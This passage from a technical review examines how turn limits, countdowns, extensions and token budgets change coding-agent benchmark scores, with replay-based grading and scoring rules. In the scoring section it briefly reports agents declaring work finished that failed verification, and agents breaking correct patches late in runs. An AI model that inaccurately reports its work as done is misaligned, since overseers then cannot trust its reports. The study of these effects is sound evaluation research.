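Gemini solved 63 of 100 tasks with no limit and 65 with a limit of 44.5 turns, in one run of each setting. Gao and Peng highlight this two-task difference as a gain of 3.17% and suggest that a moderate sense of urgency led the model to more focused solutions. Claude and GPT 4.1 solved four and five fewer tasks, respectively, at their own 75th-percentile limits. If retries did take place, the limited agent also had a second chance at tasks on which it ran out of turns.

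A difference of two tasks is well within the variation other researchers saw when they repeated an evaluation unchanged. Shepard and Albrecht ran the same agent four times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's output as repeatable as possible. Without special guidance, the agent solved between 22.8% and 27.8% of them.

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a case where variation between runs looked like an effect of the turn limit. The study tested the model nemotron-3-ultra on 30 problems with limits of 25, 50 and 150 turns, each combined with two token limits. In the first round, the standard setting of 50 turns scored lowest, at 21 out of 30, so raising or lowering the limit seemed to help. But two repeats of that setting each scored 27. A move to different computers may have contributed to the improvement.

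In that experiment, a limit still stopped 59 of the model's 71 failed runs over 18 rounds. The tasks it failed to finish in time seem to have varied from round to round.

#### A long run that went astray

Gao and Peng support their explanation with two tasks. One, sympy-22456, comes from the mathematics library SymPy, whose String class for representing text failed to rebuild an object from its own parts. With a turn limit and a countdown, Gemini found that the method for creating a String mishandled an argument that was already a String. It added one check, wrote a regression test, ran the module's tests and submitted a correct patch after 35 turns.

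The agent without a limit went wrong when it reproduced the bug. It got a less clear error, about a missing value for the text, and noticed that the object's list of arguments was empty. It tried to get rid of the error without finding out why the list was empty, and spent dozens of turns rewriting the creation method of String and of the classes above it. The rewrites produced new errors. Fixing one of them broke the code that compares two objects, and fixing that broke the code that gives each object its hash value. The agent also edited an unrelated file, undid some of its changes and tried them again, and submitted a wrong patch after 82 turns.

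The case shows why more turns don't always bring an agent closer to a solution. Each failed repair changes the code the agent must understand, and the history it rereads on every turn fills with mistaken theories. A limit of 44 turns would have stopped this run about halfway through and saved money, but the run would still have failed.

The countdown could explain the success only if it improved the diagnosis, which both agents made early in their runs. That is possible, but the successful agent may just have got a clearer error message. Gao and Peng repeated the task ten times in each condition. The agent with the limit solved it eight times and the agent without it four times, a difference that chance would produce fairly often (*p* = 0.17, Fisher's exact test).

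Gao and Peng acknowledge that the difference isn't significant, but still call the effect systematic and repeatable. They point out that the lower end of the 95% interval for the limited agent, 44%, is above the unlimited agent's 40%. They don't account for the uncertainty in the 40%, whose interval runs from 12% to 74%. They also chose the task because the limited agent had succeeded and the unlimited one had failed, so it doesn't fairly represent the effect of turn limits.

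### Granting an extension

Gao and Peng also tested the one-time extension described in the first section. In one version, Claude began with 44 turns and could receive 8 more. They compared this with an agent that had 52 turns from the start. They made the same comparison for an extension from the 50th to the 75th percentile.

| Model | Limits compared | Solved, fixed limit | Solved, extension | Change in cost |
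|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 52, or 44 + 8 | 63 | 64 | −16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.5, or 19 + 9.5 | 52 | 55 | −6% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5, or 38.75 + 10.75 | 57 | 57 | −24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.75, or 52 + 11.75 | 71 | 70 | −13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.5, or 28.5 + 16 | 65 | 64 | −24% |
| GPT 4.1 | 66.25, or 49.5 + 16.75 | 57 | 59 | −12% |

The extension was cheaper in all six comparisons, by 6% to 24%. The paper's abstract gives the range as 12% to 24%, which leaves out Gemini's 6%. Scores changed by at most three tasks, rising in three comparisons, falling in two and staying the same in one. These results are good evidence that the extension saves money but no evidence that it changes the score. Gao and Peng call the extension "unequivocally superior", which is fair only for cost.

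Their explanation of the saving is less convincing. They argue that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks, while an extension reserves them for hard ones. But a limit is only a maximum, so an agent that finishes an easy task on turn 30 has used 30 turns whether the limit is 44 or 52. A higher limit wastes turns only if it leads agents to work longer, which it seems to do. Claude averaged 41 turns per task when the countdown started at 44, 45 when it started at 52 and 50 when it started at 64. With 44 turns and a possible extension, it averaged 41.5. The saving therefore probably comes from showing the agent a smaller number. An agent that expected the extension might not save turns in the same way.

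The extension may also help agents finish. On the lower pair of limits, Claude left 3 tasks without a patch with the extension instead of 11, and Gemini left 12 instead of 24. Most of the additional patches seem to have been wrong, since Claude solved only one more task and Gemini three more.

In the second individual task, django-15161, the extension seemed to rescue a run. With a fixed limit of 64 turns, Claude spent more than 30 of them writing and debugging a single script to test 15 classes at once, and ran out of turns before submitting anything. With 52 turns and a 12-turn extension, it changed the classes one at a time and used the extension for final checks. In ten repeats, the agent with the extension succeeded four times and the agent with the fixed limit twice. Chance could explain this difference even more easily than the one for the SymPy task.

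Some evaluators give agents extra turns when a run would otherwise produce nothing to grade. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest in which coding agents plant bugs for one another to repair, each session begins with 50 turns. If required files are missing at the end, the agent gets up to three more periods of six turns. An agent that hands in nothing by turn 50 can therefore have up to 68 turns, 18 more than one that hands in poor work on time.

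### Building a library from nothing

Repairing a reported bug takes these agents about 50 turns. *NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, December 2025) varies the turn limit on longer tasks. The agent starts with an empty folder and a description averaging 18,800 tokens, and must write a complete Python library. The benchmark has 104 such tasks, and the score is the average share of the original library's tests that the agent's version passes.

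The main experiment had no turn limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness averaged 181.6 turns, took 394 on its longest run and scored 39.9%. Ding and colleagues then tested it under a series of limits. Its score rose steadily as the limit increased from 50 to 200 turns, on easy, medium and hard tasks alike, but hardly improved beyond 200.

The curve levels off slightly above the model's average run length, although many runs were longer than that. Given a standard deviation of 64 turns and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, nearly four in ten unlimited runs would have gone past 200 turns. A likely reason for the small loss is that the benchmark gives partial credit. A library that lacks its last few features still passes many tests, so a run stopped late loses only part of its score. On SWE-bench, by contrast, a patch passes or fails as a whole.

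Work counts here even if the agent never declares it finished. GPT-5 scored 21.7% even though it did not declare itself finished on 84.5% of the tasks, usually because it had stopped to ask a user what to do next.

Ding and colleagues conclude that reasoning, planning and consistency between files limit the model more than the number of turns does. That is plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model usually stops by itself after about 180 turns, so the experiment can't measure what 400 turns of useful work would achieve. The plateau reflects when the model chooses to stop as well as its ability. A model trained to keep checking and extending its library might still be improving at 200 turns.

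The plateau also provides little evidence about other models on the same tasks. Kimi K2 averaged 275 turns and once took 878, so a limit of 200 would cut short a run of average length. GPT-5 averaged 78 turns and never took more than 165, so the same limit would not affect it.

### Qwen3-Coder at 100 and 500 turns

Alibaba published two SWE-bench Verified scores for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model it released in July 2025. VentureBeat reports them as 67.0% in the standard setting and 69.6% with 500 turns. According to the news article *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, the standard setting was 100 turns in OpenHands. The score was 2.6 points higher with five times as many turns allowed.

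That difference is about the size of the gaps between competing models. At 100 turns, Claude Sonnet 4 scored about 68%, a point ahead of Qwen3-Coder. VentureBeat's list gives Claude 70.4% without stating a turn limit. Claude's lead appears to be 3.4 points if that figure is compared with Qwen's 67.0%, but 0.8 points if it is compared with Qwen's 69.6%.

Nebius, a cloud computing company, later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-Coder and five other models. Its *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* gives average scores and standard errors on 484 of the 500 tasks.

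| Model | 100 turns | 500 turns | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 66.5 ± 0.4 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, further trained by Nebius | 59.9 ± 0.1 | 61.7 ± 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 45.2 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 0.4 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, further trained by Nebius | 49.7 ± 0.9 | 50.3 ± 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 ± 0.7 | 25.7 ± 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 51.9 ± 0.2 | 50.0 ± 0.5 | −1.9 |

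The gain for the 480B model is nearly three standard errors, which supports Alibaba's result, though the effect is a little smaller. For most of the other models, the change is close to the noise. These changes are small compared with the 12-point drop that Gao and Peng calculated for Claude 4 Sonnet under a silent limit of 64 turns. Most runs on this benchmark end by turn 100. Nebius recorded 67,074 runs of the 480B model on similar tasks with a limit of 100 turns, and the average length was 64 turns.

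Qwen3-Coder-30B scored lower with 500 turns, by more than three standard errors. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts also fell, from 67.3% to 63.0%. A higher limit cannot lower an agent's expected score if the agent doesn't know the limit and only submitted patches count. So if the drop is real, either the evaluators also graded unsubmitted code and the agent damaged it during the longer runs, or the two sets of runs differed in something besides the limit. The second explanation is plausible because Nebius warns that OpenHands becomes unstable when many runs share a machine.

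With a limit of 500 turns, the context window may also fill before a run reaches the limit. Most of the models had a window of about 131,000 tokens, and Nebius had turned off history shortening. At 1,000 new tokens per turn, as in the first section's example, a run would fill that window by turn 129. The plain Qwen3-235B model had twice the space and never needed the extra, so for that model, at least, the window did not hide a larger gain.

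The set-up affected the score more than the turn limit did. Uni-Agent's *Inference and Verification*, a documentation page for another agent framework, reports 64.2% for the 480B model at 500 turns. That is lower than Nebius's score at 100 turns and 5.4 points below Alibaba's at 500.

The same page lists scores for Qwen3.5-9B of 53.8% with a 100-turn limit and 65.6% with a 200-turn limit. But Uni-Agent also doubled the context window, from 64,000 tokens to 128,000, and ran each setting only once, so we can't tell how much of the nearly 12-point difference came from the extra turns.

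### Sweeps published since the middle of 2026

Shepard and Albrecht tested whether the value of extra turns depends on the instructions given with the task. They gave their agent no guidance about the repository, general guidance, or guidance they had refined by testing it on invented bugs, and ran each version at several turn limits up to 200. The refined guidance told the agent to reproduce the bug and trace its cause before editing. The agent without guidance soon stopped benefiting from higher limits. With a limit of 200 turns, it produced only 4.0% of its patches after turn 100, compared with 12.6% for the agent with refined guidance.

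The turn limit also changed which guidance looked best. Shepard and Albrecht counted the tasks that the agent solved with one kind of guidance and neither of the others. At 50 turns, this count was lowest for the refined guidance, at 20 tasks, compared with 26 for general guidance and 25 for no guidance. At 100 turns, it was highest for the refined guidance, at 29, compared with 16 and 21. They ran each of these limits only once, so the exact counts are unreliable, but the refined guidance had the highest overall score in all four rounds at 200 turns. An evaluator who tested only at 50 turns might therefore have rejected the refined guidance.

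The agent in this experiment could see only about 16,000 tokens at a time, which lowered all its scores and probably made long runs less useful than they would be for a current agent.

Two benchmarks from August 2026 tested turn limits on tasks other than software repair. *EarthVerse* (2026), which covers earth science and natural hazards, tested GPT-5.5 with limits of 12, 24 and 96 turns, and the model scored 44.8, 54.1 and 59.7 respectively. Twelve turns were usually too few to find the data, do the calculation and check it. Extra turns helped when the agent used them to fill a specific gap in its evidence, but did harm when it reopened a calculation it had already settled.

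*DSAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on data science tasks on a working computer. Raising the limit from 15 turns to 50 increased the success rate only from 24.5% to 25.8%. The paper attributes most failures to errors in planning, reasoning and tool use. A low limit can look harmless on a benchmark like this because agents fail most of the tasks for other reasons. As agents improve, a few extra turns may decide the outcome of more runs.

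Rankings of more recent models can change with the budget too. *UserSWE* (October 2026) compares coding agents in conversation with a simulated user. A turn there is one message from the user, after which the agent may take many actions, so the numbers aren't comparable with those above. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks after one message. GPT-6-Astra was last of the four leading agents after three messages and first after eight. The eight possible budgets produced six different rankings of the four agents. The agents finished between 76.4% and 81.9%, close enough for a modest change in the budget to change which one comes first.

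## Recorded runs replayed and graded at earlier stopping points

The experiments in the previous section compared separate runs, so luck affected every comparison. They also didn't show what was in the repository when an agent ran out of turns. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues addressed both problems by replaying the recorded commands from finished runs and grading the code after every command. Each grade was the score the agent would have received if a limit or some other rule had stopped it at that point.

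### How a replay works

A replay starts from a fresh copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. A program executes the recorded commands in order, without calling the model, and saves the patch after each one. The researchers then run the hidden tests on every distinct patch and calculate the total token cost up to each command. In their newer runs, they saved the patches while the agent was working, so they didn't need to replay the commands.

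The date parser run from the first section has nine turns but only two distinct patches. The agent writes the first on turn 4, which fails because it breaks another function, and completes the second on turn 7, which passes. Grading these two patches is enough to determine the result at every possible limit. Stopped-state scoring counts the run as a failure at limits of up to six turns and as a success at limits of seven or more. Completion-only scoring counts it as a success only at limits of nine or more, because the agent submits on turn 9.

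Grading a recorded run at an earlier stopping point is exact only if the limit wouldn't have changed what the agent did before it stopped. A silent limit meets this condition, but a countdown doesn't, because an agent that sees five turns left may submit instead of running another test. Changing the prompt, asking the agent a question halfway through, or training it further can also change what it does before it stops, so Yang and colleagues used new runs to study those.

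The replay must also reproduce the original run, and tests that depend on timing or chance may give different results when rerun. The replayed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, and the researchers excluded the other three. A matching final patch makes earlier replay errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The study covers about 6,000 runs, each limited to 250 turns, by eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma, GLM and DeepSeek families. All eight ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the main one, Qwen3.6-27B, also ran in SWE-agent. Yang and colleagues kept only the SWE-bench Verified tasks for which the developers' own fix passed the hidden tests in the study's set-up. This left 293 tasks from Django and SymPy and 78 from seven other repositories. They turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and tested none of the leading commercial models, so the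 figures below may not apply to those models.

### Curves drawn from finished runs

An evaluator can plot a completion-only curve from just the length of each run and the grade of its submitted patch, without a replay. This is how Gao and Peng calculated their scores without a countdown. A stopped-state curve requires the intermediate patches, and it can look quite different.

Yang and colleagues drew such curves for Qwen3.6-27B with and without retrieved evidence about the task in its prompt. After 20 turns, the code in the repository was correct in 51% of runs with the evidence and 41% without it. By the end of the runs, the figures were 64.6% and 65.2%. An evaluator would have reported a ten-point gain from the evidence with a 20-turn limit and no gain with a 250-turn limit. The evidence helped the agent reach a fix sooner but did not help it solve more tasks.

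In a blog post about mini-SWE-agent, the SWE-bench team (2025) plotted resolve rate against the turn limit for an agent that switched randomly between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 at each turn. The combination scored higher than either model alone, and raising the limit beyond about 50 turns added little. Sonnet 4 alone climbed very slowly to its maximum, but the combination's curve resembled GPT-5's, probably because either model could submit the patch, so a run could end as soon as GPT-5 did so.

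In an earlier SWE-bench post (2025), GPT-5 scored level with Sonnet 4 in the same harness. A low turn limit would therefore probably have favoured GPT-5, just as a silent limit of 44 turns favoured Gemini 2.5 Pro over Claude 4 Sonnet in Gao and Peng's results.

The SWE-bench post on the combined agent also warns that average costs depend heavily on the limit, because agents spend most of their money on tasks they can't solve. The share spent on such tasks seems to have been smaller for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. Of its runs, 30% never contained a correct patch, and Yang and colleagues calculated that ending these after their first command would have saved 36% of the total cost.

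#### A turn cap applied after the fact

Yang and colleagues used their recorded runs to test a turn cap taken from Gao and Peng, set at the 75th percentile of run lengths. The cap would have saved 13–21% of the cost across five sets of Qwen3.6-27B runs. It lowered the score by 8 to 16 points when capped runs counted as failures, and by at most 4.3 points when the patch was graded as it stood at the cap.

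The cap is set to stop about a quarter of the runs. It lowers the score by 8 to 16 points, so between a third and two thirds of the stopped runs would have succeeded without it. Much of that loss comes from correct patches that the agent had written but not yet submitted, since grading the current patch recovers at least 3.7 points and perhaps far more.

The loss of 8 to 16 points agrees with Gao and Peng's estimate of 8 to 12 points for agents without a countdown, also under a cap that stops a quarter of runs. The two research groups used different models and harnesses.

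A cap ends a run whether or not the agent has a working patch. Yang and colleagues compared the cap with a rule that ends the run once the repository's tests have passed twice on the same patch. On the same recordings, the rule saved 18–23% of the cost, slightly more than the cap, and its score stayed within 3 points of the full runs' score. These scores predate a correction, described below, that lowered some of the results for early stopping.

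### What agents do after their own tests pass

The repository's tests passed during 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent. The agent then issued 18 more commands, mostly to run further tests, write new test scripts and tidy up. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, the agent submitted the same patch it had when the tests passed.

A passing self-test is only moderately good evidence that a patch is correct. About 30% of patches failed the hidden tests at the point when the agent's own test passed. The figure was still 28% when the agent had run the file or module containing the hidden tests' counterparts. But more turns would have fixed few of these patches. Depending on the set of tasks, 25–34% of the runs with a passing self-test had a wrong patch at that point, and only 2–6% later reached a correct one.

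The agent was poor at recognising when it had finished. When one of its own tests first passed, Yang and colleagues asked it whether it wanted to submit. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases, although the patch was already correct in 61–72% of the cases in which it continued. Changing the prompt to tell the agent to submit once the relevant tests passed, instead of telling it to test edge cases, cut the cost by only 8.4%. Gao and Peng's countdown made agents finish much sooner than this change did. The difference may be due to the models, but a countdown also gives the agent a reason to stop even if it doesn't judge the patch to be finished.

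Further training worked better than asking. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on its own runs, cut off at the point where the tests had passed twice on one patch. Across six repetitions of the training, the resulting agents cost 30% less on other tasks, and their solve rate fell by an average of 1.2 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2. An agent trained this way would probably do better than the original under a tight turn limit, with little or no change in the number of tasks it can solve.

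The effect of stopping rules varies widely between models. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, both Gemma models and GLM-4.7-Flash, the repository's tests passed during at most 6% of runs, so a rule based on those tests could hardly affect them. GLM-4.7-Flash used up all 250 turns in half of its runs, but that limit seldom affects another small model, Qwen3.8-27B, which averaged 32 turns.

Longer runs weren't reliably better. When one of two Qwen3.6-27B runs at the same task succeeded and the other failed, the more expensive run was the successful one in only 36–58% of pairs, depending on the set of tasks. The extra turns may still have helped in a particular run. Agents often take longer because they have run into difficulty, so the two runs may not have had the same chance of success to begin with.

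### When later work repairs a patch and when it breaks one

SWE-agent includes a review before submission, and Qwen3.6-27B's runs with it averaged about 90 turns instead of 51. The agent saw a self-test pass in 90% of its runs, and 66% of their cost came afterwards. Across 386 runs, this later work fixed 24 patches that had been wrong at the first passing self-test and broke 3 that had been correct.

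Stopping every run at its first passing self-test would have lost the 24 repairs and prevented the 3 breakages, for a net loss of 21 runs out of 386, or 5.4 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues break the effect of any rule that submits the current patch into three factors:

change in resolve rate = −*r* · *u* · *δ*.

Here *r* is the firing rate, the share of runs that the rule stops. Of those runs, *u* is the share in which the agent would have changed its patch if it had continued. Of the changed patches, the net repair, *δ*, is the share that go from wrong to correct minus the share that go from correct to wrong. The formula follows from counting, because a rule can't change a result if it doesn't fire or if the final patch would have been the same.

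Waiting for the tests to pass twice on one patch gives, for Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent,

0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028,

a loss of 2.8 points. In numbers of runs, the rule stops about 340 of the 386. The agent would have changed its patch in about 136 of those, and the changes would have repaired about 11 more patches than they broke. Eleven runs out of 386 is 2.8%. In return, the rule saves 54% of the cost.

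In mini-SWE-agent, the same rule lowered the same model's score by only 0.3 points. Net repair was almost identical, at 0.07, but the agent changed its patch after the stopping point in only 10% of the stopped runs, compared with 40% in SWE-agent. So the harness greatly affected how often the agent made late changes but had little effect on how good they were. A turn limit that cuts off late work could likewise lower the score in SWE-agent but not in mini-SWE-agent, even with the same model.

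Evaluators can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary logs because neither depends on the hidden tests. Only *δ* requires grading. If an agent almost never changes its patch after its tests pass, stopping it there can't lower its score much, whatever the value of *δ*.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which broke more patches than it repaired, *δ* is −0.20 when the rule stops at the first passing self-test and −0.18 when it waits for two. Stopping early therefore raised the model's score by 1.7 and 0.9 points respectively. The evidence is thin because the model has 229 usable runs, and 1.7 points is a net difference of about four of them. Yang and colleagues don't treat the gain as established. The result shows that late damage can outweigh late repair in a set of runs, but not that giving this model fewer turns would reliably improve its score.

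The positive results are also uncertain. In a repeat of the test on 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs of Qwen3.6-27B, waiting for two passes cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the score by 1.0 point. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 2 points, but the confidence interval included larger losses.

### Why replays need so many fewer tasks

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even if nothing has changed. When an evaluator compares separate runs under two turn limits, this variation affects both scores. In a replay, the evaluator grades the same run at two stopping points, so the results can differ only where stopping earlier changed the outcome.

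The number of tasks needed to detect a difference of *d* points, with an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · *σ*²/*d*²,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference across tasks. In mini-SWE-agent, the effect of stopping Qwen3.6-27B after two passes had a standard error of 0.40 points on 178 tasks. Multiplying by the square root of 178 gives a *σ* of about 5.3 points, so detecting a 2-point change takes 56 tasks.

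Yang and colleagues estimated how many tasks fresh runs would require by comparing the original agent with the trained one, with each attempting every task twice. The standard deviation was about 25 points, so the formula gives 1,184 tasks, but SWE-bench Verified has only 500. Even eight attempts per task would still require 296 tasks.

The advantage of replaying runs depends on how often the rule changes the outcome. The table shows the standard errors for the rule that waits for two passes, with two runs per task. The last column shows how many tasks fresh runs need to match the precision of one replayed task.

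| Model and harness | Replay, points | Fresh runs, points | Tasks replaced by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 0.23 | 1.81 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 0.40 | 2.68 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, mini-SWE-agent | 0.62 | 4.15 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 0.88 | 3.94 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 1.28 | 2.58 | 4.0 |

The gain from replaying runs is smallest for SWE-agent, where stopping early changes the most outcomes. A tight, silent turn limit with completion-only scoring changes even more outcomes, so the gain from replaying runs under such a limit is probably closer to the smallest in the table than to the largest.

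The effect of countdowns can't be measured this precisely, because they change the run itself. If fresh runs vary as much for other agents as they did here, confirming an effect of 3 points, such as GPT 4.1's gain from the countdown at 66 turns, would take about 527 tasks with two runs in each condition. Gao and Peng used 100 tasks. Their largest effects can be confirmed with fewer than 527, but the small ones will be hard to confirm on any benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified.

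### Which code counts as the patch

To grade the code an agent left behind, Yang and colleagues first extracted each patch with a command in Git, the version-control program. The command compares the current files with Git's staging area, where developers collect edits before saving them as a new version. If an agent had already staged its edits, the files matched the staging area and the command returned nothing, so a complete fix looked like an empty patch.

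The mistake lowered the measured resolve rates of some models by up to 7 points. Correcting it raised Gemma-4-31B from 35.8% to 42.8% and Qwen3.5-9B from 46.5% to 52.2%. The researchers had checked their scores against the official grading program, but they had given it the same faulty patches, so the two sets of scores agreed.

The error also made it look as if agents had damaged correct patches late in a run. If an agent had a correct patch when its tests passed and then staged it while preparing to submit, the patch could appear lost by the end. In a tally of 414 Qwen3.6-27B runs made before the correction, 11 patches went from correct to wrong after the first passing self-test, and only 3 went from wrong to correct. Some of those 11 were probably intact. In the repeat on new runs, submitting the last patch that had passed a self-test appeared to gain 1.3 points before the correction but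 only 0.3 after it. The correction also changed the two-pass rule's result in that repeat from no change to the 1.0-point loss given above.

The corrected method still leaves out newly created files and doesn't repair patches that the agent had only partly staged. A correct fix that needs a new file could therefore fail.

The patch an agent submits may also differ from the code in the repository. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent writes its patch to a file and submits that file. Many of these files could not be applied to the original code, although the official program can apply about half of those by using looser matching. For the same DeepSeek-V4-Flash runs at the same limit, the resolve rate was 71.7% with the original extraction, 75.2% with the correction and 68.3% when the researchers graded the submitted file wherever one was available, a range of nearly 7 points.

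### Submitted work or code left behind

When the turn limit is tight, the choice between completion-only and stopped-state scoring can reverse the order of two models. Suppose an evaluator gives two invented models the same 100 tasks with a silent limit of 30 turns. Model C submits soon after it has a fix, while model D usually goes on testing past turn 30:

| Model | Score on submitted patches | Score on the code left behind |
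|---|---|---|
| C | 35% | 40% |
| D | 5% | 60% |

Model C leads model D by 30 points under completion-only scoring and trails it by 20 under stopped-state scoring. Model D's completion-only score of 5% is weak evidence of whether it can repair software, but model C is still the better choice for someone whose tool discards unsubmitted work after 30 turns. A longer limit would narrow the gap between model D's two scores if the agent used the extra turns to submit the patches it already had.

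Real agents also differ in how soon they submit. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents write checks that test whether a program meets a written specification. On a subset of its tasks, two open-weight agents submitted 68% and 77% of the time with a limit of 30 turns, and both submitted 95% of the time with a limit of 50. The change did not affect GPT-5.6-sol. A 30-turn limit can therefore separate models by how soon they submit as well as by ability.

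The turn limit can still matter when the submission rate is high. For the two open-weight agents, the submitted checks became more faithful to the specification only when the limit rose from 50 turns to 80, and by then nearly every run already ended in a submission.

#### The case for counting only submissions

If nobody will look at the repository afterwards, submitting the patch is part of the agent's job. An automated system that receives no patch has nothing to pass on. Its owner could take the unfinished code, but would have to decide whether it was safe to use, with no indication from the agent that the work was complete.

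Completion-only scoring also avoids giving credit for a correct patch that the agent was about to change. The agent may have thought the patch was wrong, or may not have tested it. If the agent doesn't know the limit, its score under this method can't fall as the limit rises, which makes a budget curve easier to interpret.

The argument is weaker if an agent's decision to submit is a poor guide to whether its work is correct. *OPAL* (2026), in which coding agents improve libraries of computer-checked proofs, reports that agents whose work failed verification often finished voluntarily, convinced that they had succeeded.

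An evaluator who uses this rule should at least consider whether the agent knows about it. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, the message that tells the reviewing model when to recommend submission also warns that work not submitted by the limit will be lost. An agent that hasn't been told about a 30-turn limit has no reason to submit a correct patch on turn 29 instead of checking it again on turn 31.

#### The case for grading the code left behind

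When a coding agent stops during interactive use, the user still has the edited files and can run the tests and keep any working fix. Stopped-state scoring is closer to this situation, and under it a model's submission habits don't obscure its ability to repair code.

*OPAL* uses this rule but warns the agent once, after 80% of the turns, to get the project into a state that compiles. The harness then grades the project as it stands when the turns run out. This is meant to avoid rewarding unfinished exploration, so the rule can be strict as well as generous. An agent that has taken a module apart and not put it back together will score badly, even if its plan is promising.

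SWE-Bench Pro's capped setting works similarly, but without a warning. According to *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to choose a model for each task, the official harness does not show the agent the limits of 50 turns and $2, and automatically submits the current changes when a run exceeds them. Models therefore received credit for correct patches they had not submitted. Scale AI still concluded that the limits were restricting models' performance, which suggests that the agents had more left to do at turn 50 than submit a finished patch.

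A silent stop can catch an agent partway through a sensible sequence of edits. An agent that changes a function and then its callers, as a programmer might, leaves the project broken until the callers are updated. The score then depends partly on which turn the evaluator happened to choose. To grade the code, the evaluator must also identify the right changes, and the staging mistake shows that even a careful team can get this wrong.

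#### Ungraded work without a turn limit

A rule about how conversations must end can affect scores even when agents are far from a limit. TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, grades a conversation only if the agent uses a tool that ends it or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found that on the airline tasks, one harness, Generalist, often ended on a message to the customer without either happening. The ungraded conversations had a median of nine actions.

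The researchers replayed the agents' actions and applied the benchmark's own grading. On 41 tasks, Generalist's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, while accuracy barely changed for a rival harness whose conversations had mostly been graded already. Among 27 recorded evaluations, 48 of the 351 pairs changed order. Counting the agents in a log that reached the turn limit would not have revealed the problem, because the ungraded conversations had stopped early.

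## Experiments that change the total number of tokens

A turn limit restricts how often an agent may act, but not how much it may read or write. One turn may contain a short command that lists files, while another may contain several thousand tokens of reasoning and a rewritten module. In Gao and Peng's unlimited runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 13 times as much per turn as GPT 4.1. Harnesses also differ in whether they allow one command per model call or several. For these reasons, some evaluators set the budget in tokens instead.

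### Turns and tokens as units

*SWE-Duel*, the contest in which coding agents plant bugs for one another, gives every agent 50 turns per session but warns that these turn counts "do not represent equal compute". When both models ran in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 5,900 tokens in its median repair session and MiniMax-M3 wrote 11,100.

To see whether this affected the ranking of agents by repair skill, the researchers gave each of the 11 agents the same budget of 638,976 output tokens, the smallest total that any of them had used. They drew each agent's finished repair sessions in random order until the budget ran out, ranked the agents on those sessions, and repeated this 1,000 times. The only change in the ranking was that the two Claude Opus 4.8 agents swapped positions. GPT-5.5, run with two different harnesses, kept the first two places.

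This result doesn't show how the ranking would look if each run had the same token budget. The cap applied to each participant's total, so an agent that writes a lot had fewer sessions in the sample, but no session was shortened. MiniMax-M3 typically had 53 sessions and Opus 4.8 in mini-SWE-agent had 101.

Evaluators also count tokens differently. Some count only what the model writes, and others count everything it reads and writes, including the history it rereads on every turn. In *SWE-Duel*, GPT-5.5 wrote about 11% less per repair session in OpenAI's Codex harness than in mini-SWE-agent, but each Codex session cost $3.71, compared with $1.64 in mini-SWE-agent. The price per token was the same, so the difference must come almost entirely from the text the harness sent to the model. Two agents with equal output budgets can therefore cost very different amounts.

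*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of agents that build circuit simulations, describes a successful run of 153 model calls. The history grew to 164,000 tokens, and each call added a few hundred tokens of output. If the history grew at an even rate, the total count for the run would be about 12.5 million tokens, more than 70 times the length of the final history.

In the same study, one model passed only 1 of 48 construction runs with a cap of 115,000 output tokens, because it used up the budget before it had written anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The larger budget also reduced the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, since almost all the energy used under the smaller budget had gone to runs that produced nothing. In a small control on two tasks, the instructions still gave the limit as 115,000 tokens while the harness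 allowed 230,000. All four runs passed, compared with one of eight on the same tasks under the real limit of 115,000. The agent evidently needed the extra tokens, and it used them despite being told of the lower limit.

### The AI Security Institute's experiment

McFadyen and colleagues tested much larger budgets in a study published in June 2026. They used three Claude models (Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three GPT models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. Two of their benchmarks cover software work, with 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 86 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct, and five times without.

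Two features of the harness allowed very long runs. The first was context compaction. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier turns with a summary to avoid overflowing the context window. The second was the repeated submission described in the second section. After each answer, the harness prompted the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach. A run ended when the agent reached the token cap or learned that it had succeeded, or when a second model judged its last three or more submissions equivalent.

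| | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in published evaluations | 50 to 250 turns | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours |
| The same limits in tokens | 473,000 to 16 million | 932,000 to 7.3 million |
| Cap in the experiment | 30 million | 10 million |
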